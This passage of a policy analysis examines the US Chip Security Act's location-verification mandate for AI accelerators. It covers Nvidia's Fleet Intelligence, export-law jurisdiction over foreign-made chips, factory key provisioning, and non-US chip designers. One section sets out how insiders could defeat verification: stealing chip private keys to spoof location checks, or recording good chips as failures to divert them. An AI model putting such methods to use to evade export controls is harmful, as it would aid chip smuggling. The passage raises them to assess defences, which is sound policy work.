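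Effectiveness is a bigger worry. CSET expects location checks to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but it also finds "significant shortcomings" that have had too little attention and limit the checks' net value. Advocates of the bill tend to mention the leads and not the shortcomings. If CSET is right, the checks would help detect smuggling, but investigators would still have to follow up on the leads. CBO assumes that the bill would add work for only ten officials, at a cost of $12 million between 2026 and 2031, and that work includes writing the rules, processing licences and preparing reports for Congress.

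CSET wants regulators to let companies try different methods at first and to settle on the best later. Huizenga's bill allows this because it offers a choice of mechanisms at the start and provides for later assessments of stronger ones. The bill leaves out CSET's other main recommendations. CSET wants one body to know where every chip should be, even after several changes of owner, and a trusted third party, certified by BIS, to run the servers so that companies don't check themselves.

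### Nvidia's objection, and Nvidia's product

A chip industry trade group that includes Nvidia had argued against tracking, saying it was untested and might not be technically feasible, Eastland reports. Nvidia's own statements weaken that argument. According to Transformer, the company says its GPUs can already gather the timing data that location checks need. By December 2026 Nvidia was also offering Fleet Intelligence to support US government audits.

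Fleet Intelligence is a program that customers install on their servers. It reads data from the GPUs without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia introduced the program in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. It works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can prove cryptographically that they are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. The millions of Hoppers in use can be on the list without that proof.

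Nvidia made enrolment compulsory for some customers in two steps. It first told cloud companies in Southeast Asia that they had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to its chips. At that point the software was voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used it, according to Tom's Hardware. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it was extending the requirement to "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the announcement came the day before Jensen Huang met House committees in private to answer questions about diverted chips.

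The leading designer requires its customers to track their accelerators, so it is very hard to maintain that nobody can. But nobody has yet shown that tracking works against owners who are determined to cheat. Fleet Intelligence runs only where a customer installs it, so a smuggler could remove it, and a dishonest customer could leave some chips out.

Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but it has not disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalty, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid adds that the company gave no start date and did not say how auditors would check locations. The data goes to Nvidia's own service, so Nvidia would be looking for evidence that its own customers, and perhaps its own sales staff, had broken the law. CSET wants a third party to prevent this conflict of interest.

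The requirement also rests on Nvidia's own terms of business, so it binds only Nvidia's customers, and Nvidia can change it whenever the political pressure eases. A statute would bind Google, AMD and Amazon as well, and Nvidia could not change it.

The Chip Security Act's binding requirement covers only illegal diversion, although the Commerce Department's initial study under the Act also covers mechanisms to detect illegal access. Commerce has dealt with remote use in a separate rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Nvidia says it will apply the rule worldwide.

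### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

US export law applies to goods in the United States and to American-made goods anywhere. An accelerator made in Taiwan is neither, even if Nvidia designed it in California. The foreign direct product rule, section 734.9 of the Export Administration Regulations, extends the law to many such goods by covering certain items that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. The Commerce Department writes these regulations and can amend them without a vote in Congress.

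The rule has several versions, and the one for advanced chips dates from October 2022. It involves three questions:

- Is the chip powerful enough? The performance thresholds are those of 3A090 and 4A090, the same classifications that the Chip Security Act uses.
- Does it depend on American technology? A chip qualifies if it is the direct product of listed US technology or software, such as design tools, or if it comes from a plant where a major piece of equipment is itself a product of such technology. Practically every factory that can make a leading accelerator has equipment of that kind.
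- Where is it going? In the October 2023 version, the destinations included China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and a group of others, mostly in the Middle East and Central Asia.

The rule has worked on foreign factories before. In 2020 the Commerce Department used an earlier version to stop foundries from making chips for Huawei with American tools. TSMC stopped supplying the company that September, without Taiwan having to pass a law.

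The list of destinations is the least stable part. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended licence requirements for advanced chips to almost the whole world, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the change. The same chip could therefore need an American licence in one month and not in another. This makes the October 2023 list a sensible baseline for testing how far the new Act would extend, though Commerce can lengthen it.

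### Four chips

The most important case for smuggling is an Nvidia GPU that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a distributor sells to Malaysia. The chip easily meets the rule's tests for performance and American technology, but Malaysia was not on the October 2023 country list. The rule still applies if the seller knows that the chip will go on to China. Otherwise, the rule on its own may not cover the first sale, even if the seller deliberately avoided asking.

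Chips might also come under US export law in other ways. The law usually covers foreign goods when controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of their value, so a GPU with a die from TSMC's plant in Phoenix could qualify even if it was packaged in Taiwan. A chip that passed through an American warehouse would qualify too. It would be strange, though, if the law covered two GPUs in a Malaysian rack but not an identical third because it had been shipped by a different route.

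The Chip Security Act could close the gap, but it does not do so explicitly. It requires a mechanism on "any" covered chip reexported to a foreign country, with no exception for friendly destinations. But it takes its definition of "reexport" from the 2018 Act, which defines the term for items already subject to US controls. CBO's analysis adds to the doubt because it treats the mechanism as a condition of getting or keeping an export licence, which would not apply to a sale that needs no licence.

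The wider reading seems better because diversion through countries like Malaysia is the reason for the bill, and a breach of the Act counts as a breach of export law whether or not the sale needed a licence. A distributor in Penang would probably dispute this reading, but Commerce could settle the question without asking Malaysia or Taiwan by adding countries to the foreign direct product rule when it writes the new regulations.

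**A Google TPU in Google's own data centre in Finland.** The trigger is the same even though Google sells nothing and keeps control of the chip, because a shipment counts as an export or reexport even when the sender and recipient are the same company. If the TPU travels directly from Taiwan, the doubts about jurisdiction are the same as in the Malaysian case, because Finland was not on the 2023 list either.

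Google could comply easily. It is headquartered in California and runs the building itself, so it could certify periodically that it can account for all its chips in the building. Commerce might accept that without requiring any pings. The requirement would then be real but would produce only the company's word, which is probably good enough for finding smuggled chips but much less useful to a foreign government that wants to know what Google is doing.

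**An accelerator that a Korean company designs, makes in Korea with American tools and sells to Japan** would meet the first two tests if it were fast enough, but its destination would keep it outside the rule. Japan was not on the 2023 list, so the sale would need a US licence only in special cases, for example if the buyer belonged to a Chinese company.

The Act's phrase "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" describes the chip well enough and does not depend on the designer's nationality. But the requirement again applies only if the chip is subject to US export controls, and the waiver clause is written on the assumption that some foreign chips will fall outside the requirement. If Samsung were the designer, it could not use the foundry exemption, which covers only companies that make chips designed by others.

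Commerce could extend the rule to this sale, as it did to foundries that worked for Huawei. The legal argument would be much the same, but Washington would be telling one ally what security features to put in a chip for another, which would make the politics very different. The United States can claim this authority on its own, but a Korean company that resented the demand might start replacing its American tools and software.

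The Commerce Department claims authority over some Huawei accelerators made and sold in China. In May 2025 it warned that Huawei's Ascend processors had probably been made in breach of US export rules, because they depended on American technology or equipment at some stage. A sale from Huawei to another Chinese company could count as an in-country transfer.

The requirement makes no sense in China, however, because it is meant to show whether someone has diverted a chip to a country of concern, and China is one. Huawei would have no reason to add an American tracking mechanism, and BIS cannot make it do so. If Huawei sold the same chip to a Malaysian data centre, Washington could threaten the buyer with penalties, which might well stop the sale, but it could not make the chip respond to a location check.

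## What do allied factories contribute to a chip's security?

Factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce most of the parts in American-designed accelerators, and one of these factories probably gives each chip the secret key that proves its identity. A designer can get a working mechanism into its chips without any allied law, because factories build and test what their customers specify. The third premise holds reasonably well when the aim is to catch smugglers. It is weaker if someone has enough to gain from bribing factory staff, and it fails if the people checking the chips distrust the designer or the factory.

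### From circuit to tested die

The designer decides what security features the circuit has. The central one is a hardware root of trust, a small, separate circuit that holds the chip's secret key and lets the chip run only firmware that the designer has signed. Google's OpenTitan project publishes one such circuit for anyone to use, and the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group, publishes another, Caliptra. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to build Caliptra into their products, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on verifying rules for AI training. Open designs help because outsiders can search them for backdoors. No factory takes part in the design, and the resulting files specify what the chip should contain, which may differ from what the factory makes.

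TSMC then prints the circuit on silicon wafers, mostly in Taiwan and partly in Phoenix. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 per cent (range 85 to 95) of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity, meaning 5 nanometres and below. Samsung, Intel and others share the remainder. Epoch AI also estimates that accelerators from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12 per cent of advanced wafers in 2025. The rest went into phones, PCs and other products.

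The foundry determines whether a chip's root of trust is built as designed. A dishonest foundry could change the circuit, and such a change can be very hard to find in a finished chip. A foundry can also read any secret built into the circuit. In Caliptra, for example, the code that first unlocks a new chip for testing is built into the circuit and is the same in every chip. Dies are identical at this stage, so the foundry's record is a count of wafers for each customer, and each wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies.

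Before the wafer is cut up, a tester touches each die with fine probes to check that it works. TSMC or a specialist test company does this, presumably in Taiwan for most accelerators. This wafer test is also the first chance to mark each die individually. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes the tester writing a unique 256-bit number into each chip at about this point, so that the manufacturer can track it through the later steps. The number goes into one-time memory, such as fuses, which can't be changed back once written. The tester can then lock the chip so that it is useless if stolen on the way to the next plant. The result is a list of individual chips with a test result for each, which is far more useful to an investigator than a wafer count.

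### Memory and packaging

Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply about four-fifths of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by revenue. SK Hynix had 50 per cent of the revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from 58 per cent in the first, and Samsung had 33 per cent, up from 21, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by Kwon (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Micron, the only other maker, had about 17 per cent. Samsung may now be ahead of SK Hynix, since the brokerage Bernstein estimates that it sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion.

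Allied memory makers strongly influence how many accelerators anyone can build, but they add little to a chip's security. Although the memory does not hold the chip's identity key, it does affect the signed report that the chip produces about its own state. On some Hopper GPUs, Nvidia's repair process permanently switches off a faulty memory channel. Nvidia warned customers that this changes the measurements in the report and makes older drivers reject it. An investigator who didn't know about the repair might mistake the changed measurements for signs of tampering.

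Data on HBM shipments is unusually public. Bernstein based its estimate on South Korean export statistics, which show how much memory leaves each region and where it goes. In September 2026, 22 per cent of the exports went to Malaysia. Because HBM is of little use until somebody packages it with a processor, advanced packaging may be growing outside Taiwan, or some of the memory may only have been passing through. Customs figures don't show which accelerators the memory went into, so they aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

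Accelerators take up a larger share of packaging than of any earlier production step except memory supply. Epoch AI estimates that the four US designers used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, and over 90 per cent of its HBM by value. Their share of packaging has since fallen because TSMC roughly doubled its capacity during 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts it at 80 to 85 per cent. Someone counting accelerators would therefore learn more at a packaging plant than at a wafer factory, which mostly makes chips for other products.

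Packaging also gives the chip some physical protection. The layers and dense connections of a modern package make it hard to reach the silicon without destroying it, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the H100's security features by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University.

Dies made in Phoenix now go to Taiwan for packaging. In March 2025, TSMC announced that it would build two advanced packaging plants in Arizona. Once they open, some accelerators could go from bare wafer to finished package under American jurisdiction.

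### How a chip gets its identity

After packaging, a tester powers up the whole chip for a final test. This is the usual point at which a manufacturer loads keys, and it matters more to chip security than anything else the factories do. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes one way to do it:

1. The tester unlocks the chip with a code and loads special software, which the chip accepts only if it carries the right signature.
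2. The chip generates its own secrets from random noise and stores them permanently. The private key never leaves the chip.
3. The chip sends out the matching public key, with a code showing that the key came from a genuine chip.
4. A provisioning appliance, a guarded server on the factory floor, checks the code. It then signs a certificate that links the public key to that chip.
5. The tester stores the certificate on the chip, and the appliance sends a copy to an online registry.

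In the alternative method, the appliance creates the secrets and sends them to the chip in encrypted form. In both methods, the factory equipment has a signing key, which the appliance keeps in a hardware security module, a device built to resist key theft.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a similar sequence. The chip moves from the raw state to test, manufacturing and then production, and can't go back because each move permanently changes its fuses. The tester loads the secrets in the manufacturing state, while the chip still accepts certain commands that it will later reject. The guide places all this at final test but lets the company using Caliptra choose the stage.

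It also matters who signs the certificate, and where. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a presentation by Trippel, Munjal and other Google and Microsoft engineers, describes three arrangements. A company that makes chips for itself, as Google does with TPUs, can load the secrets and sign the certificates on its own equipment, or store the certificate requests and sign them later. A company that builds chips for one customer can load the secrets and let the customer sign the certificates when the chips arrive. A company that sells on the open market loads the secrets and signs the certificates itself, then ships the chips ready to use. Nvidia's business is closest to the third arrangement.

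The leading designers don't appear to have published where they install identity keys in their chips. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an Nvidia white paper, explains that Nvidia burns a unique private key into each H100, keeps the public key and destroys all copies of the private key during manufacturing. The H100 thus has an identity key, even though Fleet Intelligence offers cryptographic proof only for later generations. For Blackwell, Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* adds only that the key is "fused at the time of manufacturing". Neither document names the plant or country where this happens.

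Nvidia (2026) describes how it certifies a different product, the switch trays that connect GPUs in its server racks. Nvidia keeps a senior signing authority at its headquarters, and lower authorities assigned to each manufacturing facility certify the individual devices. Gu and colleagues found what looks like the same layer in the H100, where an Nvidia "provisioner" certificate sits directly above the chip's own. Nvidia therefore probably certifies its GPUs in or near the plants that test them, which for most chips would be in Taiwan. That is an inference, and a member of Congress who wanted to know whether American inspectors could enter the building where certification happens would have to ask Nvidia.

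Server assembly comes last. Of Nvidia's contract manufacturers, Fabrinet works mainly in Thailand, while Hon Hai and Wistron are Taiwanese and have also been setting up plants in Texas. Some identities start at this stage because they belong to a circuit board rather than the accelerator. In the switch trays, for example, a separate security chip holds the key. Some GPU boards also carry a second root of trust, which checks the GPU's firmware before it starts. The assembler's paperwork may be more useful than these security features for finding smuggled chips, since it can show which accelerators went into which server and who bought it.

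### What could a dishonest insider do?

The most obvious attack is to steal the chips' private keys. Suppose a smuggler moves 1,000 Blackwells, worth about $37 million, to Shenzhen and has bought copies of their private keys from a technician. A small computer in Johor could then answer the location checks for them within milliseconds and with valid signatures, so the server in Singapore would not detect the fraud. If a chip generates its own key and never reveals it, the technician has nothing to copy. Nvidia's promise to destroy all copies of the H100's keys seems to imply that copies exist for a while, so the H100 may not have this protection.

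An insider might instead trick the appliance into certifying a key that belongs to no real chip. To prevent this, OpenTitan makes each chip authenticate itself first. The design assumes that neither the foundry nor the company that packages and tests the chips can keep secrets, but also that the two won't work together to defeat the authentication. The second assumption is less safe for leading accelerators, because TSMC both fabricates them and does their CoWoS packaging. If TSMC also does the final test, one company would fill both roles.

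Staff at a packaging plant may be able to steal chips without breaking any cryptography. If a plant packaged a million accelerators a year and its staff recorded 1 per cent of the good ones as failures, they could steal 10,000 chips, worth about $370 million at Blackwell prices. If nobody had entered those chips in the registry, no server would check their location. Most of them would probably still work, because the bill doesn't require a chip to stop working when it has no valid certificate. The designer's best defence is to compare the list of dies that passed wafer test with the chips that later received certificates, and to insist on witnessing the destruction of the rejects.

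The fourth possibility is a change to the circuit itself. This would require several skilled engineers and would affect every chip made from the altered pattern, so an intelligence service is more likely to attempt it than a smuggling ring is. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* calls supply-chain attacks in general a major global problem but doesn't cover how to solve them.

No theft of accelerator keys from a factory seems to have become public, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because a competent thief would keep it secret. A better reason not to be alarmed is that smugglers currently have easier options. They can buy chips through a front company or remove Nvidia's tracking software, and neither requires an accomplice at a test plant. Corrupting factory staff would become attractive only if the other checks closed those routes.

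### Which mechanisms depend on the factories?

The Chip Security Act's simplest options need no new factory step. An auditor can count the accelerators in a Malaysian data centre and compare their serial numbers with the sales records. A company that certifies its own chips relies on the same kind of paperwork. A location check in software needs a protected key, but the key is already in the chip, and the designer can change the software after the sale.

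More ambitious mechanisms depend more on the factories. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that run only with a valid licence. Each chip has memory that can be written only once, and the manufacturer can write it in a trusted facility, before an owner has the chance to interfere with the chip's power supply. The protection therefore depends on the facility's security. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can check how the accelerator is used. They call for monitoring the supply chain for the enclosures and second processors "to the satisfaction of all relevant parties".

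| Mechanism | What it needs from factories | New step for allied plants? |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and inventories | Serial numbers and shipping records | No |
| Certification by the chips' owner | Serial numbers and shipping records | No |
| Location checks in software | An identity key in each chip, with a certificate | No, if the existing keys are sound |
| Location checks with better-protected keys | A stronger root of trust and stricter key loading | Yes, at fabrication and test |
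| Operating licences and off-switches | New circuits, and secrets written in a trusted facility | Yes, at fabrication and test |
| Tamper-proof enclosures | New parts, sealed around the chip under supervision | Yes, and new suppliers |

The version of the bill that Huizenga offered in June would not direct Commerce to require anything in the last two rows, so the first rule could probably rely on what the factories already do. That would make it easier to act without waiting for Taipei and Seoul. Later rules might not be able to rely on existing practice, because the bill would also direct Commerce to study stronger mechanisms.

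### Contract or law?

A chip designer can change what a Taiwanese factory does without action by Taiwan's parliament. Nvidia specifies the circuit and tests it pays for, so if Congress required a better root of trust, TSMC would receive the change as a new specification from a customer. Nvidia's signing authorities for its switch trays show how much control a designer can already have over its suppliers' work. Four American companies buy most of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, and they have nowhere else to get it on the same scale. TSMC therefore has good reason to add a few testing steps rather than lose these customers, who in turn have good reason to specify only what TSMC can do.

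A contract can require more than the specification does. A designer can demand cameras in the test hall, a complete record of each chip, the right to send auditors, and that the factory bear a share of the losses if keys leak. The designer can also choose methods that leave the factory with less to steal. If each chip generates its own key, the factory can send the public key over a secure connection, and the designer can sign the certificate in California. Trippel and colleagues' first two arrangements both allow signing away from the factory. The Commerce Department could require similar measures without consulting an ally, and this would probably improve security more than a Taiwanese law that copied the American one.

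But contracts work only between companies that want to keep doing business with each other. If Nvidia suspects that a test plant's managers are selling chips, it can ask for the records, and the managers can hand over false ones. Nvidia can cancel its orders, but it can't search an office or seize a computer. The Commerce Department can't either. The bill would let the department demand information from manufacturers, but it wouldn't let officials enter a plant in Hsinchu. TSMC has good reason to answer truthfully, but a dishonest employee doesn't, and the American government would usually have to rely on what the company reports about its employees.

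The state where a plant stands holds the power to inspect it against its owner's wishes, compel its records and imprison its technicians. Taiwan already uses that power to protect its chip industry. In August 2025 its prosecutors brought charges under the National Security Act against three people over the theft of trade secrets from TSMC's 2-nanometre process. They didn't need a chip security agreement with Washington to do it. In that case, however, the victim was Taiwan's most important company. A technician who sold the identity keys of Nvidia's chips would mainly harm an American company and American export policy, and prosecutors would have to find an existing offence that fitted. They might well find one, since copying a customer's secret keys closely resembles stealing its trade secrets.

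Protecting chips against smugglers would take fairly little new agreement with allies. Taiwan and the United States have had an agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases since 2002, so American prosecutors can already ask for evidence from a factory. Taiwan could cover most of what contracts can't by making it a clear offence to tamper with a chip's identity and promising to inspect when an American investigator has good grounds. Neither step would require Taiwan to impose its own chip security mandate or make production conditional on one. South Korea would need to do even less because it mainly contributes memory, which holds no keys.

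This changes if the people relying on the mechanism don't trust the Americans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted supply chains among the severe, unsolved problems of on-chip verification, especially between the United States and China. It adds that most high-performance chips seem to reach the market without some basic precautions, such as having leading outside experts try to break them. Moving the signing of certificates to California would reassure Congress, but it would give a Chinese inspector more reason to suspect that Washington could create false chip identities at will. He would want to see the keys loaded, and count the chips, in plants that American law can't require to admit him.

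## Could chips designed outside the United States escape the mandate?

Buyers in China can and do choose accelerators that a US mandate wouldn't cover. Buyers elsewhere have much less choice, because designers in South Korea, Japan, Europe and Taiwan sell very few accelerators. The fourth premise, that buyers cannot switch to chips outside the mandate, therefore holds for now everywhere but China. An allied agreement would not remove that exception, because Korean or Dutch rules wouldn't bind Huawei either.

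### How much of China's market is Chinese?

Companies shipped 2.008 million AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm IDC that Baptista and Pan reported for Reuters. Nvidia still led with 678,000 chips, or 34 per cent, but its shipments had fallen 44 per cent in a year. Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 per cent, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 per cent, Cambricon 5 per cent, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 per cent and Hygon 3 per cent.

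Here too, chip counts are a poor guide to computing power. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) estimates that the H20, which Nvidia made for China to comply with US rules, is about six times less powerful than the H200. IDC did not specify which Nvidia chips it had counted, or whether it had included smuggled ones. The 678,000 Nvidia chips would equal 678,000 H100s if they were all H200s, which match the H100 in peak arithmetic, but only about 113,000 if they were all H20s. Huawei's 572,000 chips would equal about 380,000 H100s if they averaged two-thirds of an H100, as Epoch AI's 2025 estimates imply. Nvidia may therefore have supplied less than a third as much computing power as Huawei, or almost twice as much.

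Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market also differ. Jensen Huang put it at zero in May 2026 because Nvidia had officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers that year, Tom's Hardware reported in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. IDC's 678,000 chips presumably came from stock already in the country, smugglers, or both. For 2025, Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share at 40 per cent, while the research firm TrendForce counted 2.2 million Nvidia chips in a market of 4 million, or 55 per cent.

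Forecasts, at least, show foreign suppliers losing share of China's AI server market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that in June TrendForce expected their share to fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. Chinese chip companies would have 56 per cent, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves the other 23 per cent. By August, TrendForce was forecasting a 90 per cent share for Chinese designs. Beijing is also encouraging the shift by requiring Chinese companies to get its approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows.

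Chinese designers could gain a larger share of China's market without gaining a larger share of the world's computing power. IDC expects accelerator shipments in China to grow by 19 per cent in 2026, and TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese processors to grow by more than 83 per cent. The world's computing power has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. If Chinese designers ship 83 per cent more chips, their average chip must be about 40 per cent more powerful for them to keep their share of the world total.

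Chinese chips are also weaker substitutes for Nvidia's in frontier training than in other work, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology attributes the remaining advantage of Nvidia's H200 over Huawei's Ascend chips partly to mature software and better networking across large clusters. Huawei has been working on the networking, and Tom's Hardware reports that it plans to sell its Atlas SuperPods, clusters of 8,192 Ascend 950 chips, in South Korea.

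Supporters of a US mandate should worry about sales such as a Huawei cluster in South Korea. The US government could only threaten the buyer with penalties, whereas the South Korean government could forbid the purchase or require inspections. An agreement among allies would therefore limit which foreign chips their data centres may install, which Congress can't do.

### What limits Chinese production

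Chinese designers still depend on foreign suppliers, although less than they used to. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank in Washington, notes that TSMC was making Huawei's Ascend 910 in 2019. After the United States cut off that supply in 2020, Huawei turned to SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC has to use older lithography machines because the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced ones to China. In 2024 it emerged that Huawei had also obtained TSMC dies through another company.

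Memory is the other constraint on Chinese chip production. Samsung supplied much of the HBM in Chinese accelerators until December 2024, when new US rules stopped the sales. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its Ascend 950 generation would use its own memory. If Huawei can make enough of it, South Korea will lose much of its influence over Chinese production, and SMIC's capacity will matter more.

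ITIF argues that US controls have sped up China's efforts to supply itself, but Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says* (2025) reports a researcher's judgement that the controls had so far helped American companies keep their lead. Both could be right, because a company that loses its supplier falls behind at first but has a stronger reason to build a replacement. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, on the Biden administration's 2025 chip rule, CSIS put Huawei at least one to two generations behind in both chip performance and fabrication capacity, and expected no quick replacement for Nvidia. Huawei's shipments have nearly doubled in the past year, but that alone doesn't show it has closed the performance gap.

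A location check would give China little additional reason to build its own chips, because Washington already bars Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best ones. The allied agreements that matter for Chinese designs are the ones Park has in mind, on sales of memory and chipmaking tools.

### South Korea's designers

FuriosaAI, founded in Seoul in 2017, has the clearest production figures of any allied designer. Its RNGD chip went into mass production in January 2026. TSMC makes the chip, ASUS builds the card, and SK Hynix is a partner, according to ZDNet Korea's *퓨리오사AI, 2세대 칩 '레니게이드' 양산 개시*. The first batch was 4,000 cards. The company plans to ship 20,000 in 2026 and more than 40,000 in 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies' *FuriosaAI's $620M Bet* (2026), a newsletter article.

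FuriosaAI's RNGD card performs 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has 48 gigabytes of HBM3 memory, according to Dong-Ilbo's *퓨리오사AI, NPU ‘RNGD’ 양산 돌입··· ‘한국 넘어 세계시장 향한다’* (2026). The card is about a quarter as fast as an H100, so the 20,000 cards planned for 2026 equal about 5,000 H100s. Perhaps a fifth of new American-designed computing power goes abroad, which would be about 6 million H100-equivalents in 2026. FuriosaAI's whole output could replace less than 0.1 per cent of that.

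Dong-A Ilbo reports that FuriosaAI expects customers to keep training models on GPUs and to buy its cards for inference, where their 180-watt power draw is an advantage. According to Jacobs, in *Startup FuriosaAI moves toward mass production with an AI chip*, the company aims for inference performance comparable to that of Nvidia's A100 and H100, which were launched in 2020 and 2022. It has found customers in South Korea, where Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, began renting out its RNGD chips over the cloud in August, according to ServerNews' *Samsung запустила в Южной Корее NPUaaS на базе ИИ-ускорителей FuriosaAI RNGD* (2026). In October, investors put $620 million into the company at a valuation of $2.9 billion, four times the previous one, according to Peddie (2026), in *FuriosaAI raises $620 million for RNGD*.

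Rebellions, also Korean, has a much more powerful chip. A rack of 32 Rebel100 accelerators performs 64 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Clubic's *Cette start-up coréenne va casser les prix de l'IA*, so each accelerator is roughly equal to an H100. Samsung fabricates the dies, packages them and supplies 144 gigabytes of HBM3E for each accelerator. Rebellions could switch to memory from SK Hynix, which, like Samsung, owns shares in the company. Rebellions planned to begin shipping in the second half of 2026, according to *Rebellions readies Rebel100 shipments as AI inference demand grows* (Wang, 2026), but it doesn't seem to have announced volumes.

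South Korea's state-backed Korea National Growth Fund was one of two lead investors in a $400 million round that valued the chip designer Rebellions at about $2.34 billion, according to Evertiq's *AI chip firm Rebellions raises $400 million ahead of IPO* (2026). Rebellions was the fund's first investment. Over the next few years the company probably has the best chance of any allied designer of becoming a real alternative to Nvidia, because it can get its design, fabrication, packaging and memory from Korean companies. It would need to sell 100,000 Rebel100 chips a year to match 1 per cent of the computing power the industry sold in 2025.

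### Japan, Europe and Taiwan

Japan's best-known accelerator designer is Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that developed its first chip, MN-Core, with Kobe University. TSMC made it on a 12-nanometre process. A supercomputer that used MN-Core came first in the June 2020 ranking of the world's most energy-efficient machines (Ohara, 2024, *日本が開発したAIプロセッサーMN-Core 2 Hot Chips 2024で注目を浴びたオモシロCPU*). The chip also beat Nvidia's A100 in peak 16-bit speed. Yet Preferred Networks remained a small supplier while Nvidia sold millions of accelerators, because a good chip was not enough to win customers who had already written their software for Nvidia's.

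Preferred Networks now plans a five-year research project with the American company Tenstorrent. NEDO, a Japanese state agency, selected the project for support in October 2026. Preferred Networks and Tenstorrent's *PFN and Tenstorrent Selected for NEDO Project on xPU Design and Development* (2026) says the companies will work on commercial products after the research, so the new processor may not compete with American chips until the 2030s.

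Fujitsu is developing an inference chip on a similar timescale. Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, would make it on a 1.4-nanometre process around 2029. The first stage will cost about $360 million, and the state will pay two-thirds if it approves the project, according to ServerNews' *Fujitsu планирует выпуск 1,4-нм NPU для ИИ-систем*. Rapidus has yet to mass-produce anything, and it aims to start with a less advanced process in the second half of fiscal year 2027 (Rapidus, 2026). Fujitsu is also hedging by planning to combine its own processor with an Nvidia GPU by 2030, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Japanskt neuronnätschip i 1,4 nm om tre år*.

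The Japanese investment group SoftBank owns most of Arm, a British company that licenses its processor designs to other firms. SoftBank bought Graphcore, a British accelerator designer, in 2024 and has since bought Ampere, which designs general-purpose processors. Of the three, only Graphcore worked mainly on AI accelerators, and it had struggled to sell them before the purchase. A US mandate could bind Ampere directly if it moved into accelerators, because it is a California company.

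European designers are at an earlier stage. In 2025 the European Union's supercomputing programme awarded the Dutch company Axelera AI up to €61.6 million to develop an inference chip for data centres, and the French start-up VSORA raised money to bring its own inference chip into production. Taiwanese firms are strong in designing chips for other companies. Alchip works on Amazon's Trainium, for instance, and MediaTek has reportedly joined Google's work on TPUs. Those chips count as American designs under a mandate, so the growth of Taiwanese design firms doesn't by itself reduce US coverage.

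| Designer | Accelerator | Foundry | Memory | Volume | State support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuriosaAI, South Korea | RNGD, in production | TSMC | HBM3; SK Hynix is a partner | 20,000 planned for 2026, over 40,000 for 2027 | Investment from KDB Capital, part of a state-owned bank |
| Rebellions, South Korea | Rebel100, shipments due from late 2026 | Samsung | HBM3E from Samsung | None announced | Investment from the Korea National Growth Fund |
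| Preferred Networks, Japan | MN-Core series; successor in research | TSMC for the first MN-Core | Stacked memory planned for the successor | None announced | NEDO project |
| Fujitsu, Japan | Inference chip, due around 2029 | Rapidus | None announced | None yet | Two-thirds of first-stage costs, if approved |

Most of these companies rely on American partners. FuriosaAI is developing its next chip with Broadcom, Tenstorrent will supply part of Preferred Networks' processor, and IBM has helped Rapidus develop its manufacturing process. The companies also need factories that use American equipment, so the Commerce Department could extend its rules to their chips.

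### What would rapid foreign growth do to coverage?

Non-American designs could grow much faster than they have so far. Suppose, for illustration, that they make up 5 of the 100 units in the world's stock when a mandate on all new American designs takes effect. The industry then adds 100 units in the first year and 200 in the second, and no chips are retired. Non-American designs make up 15 per cent of the units added in the first year and 25 per cent in the second.

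| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Non-American designs | 5 (5%) | 20 (10%) | 70 (17.5%) |
| American designs sold before the mandate | 95 (95%) | 95 (47.5%) | 95 (24%) |
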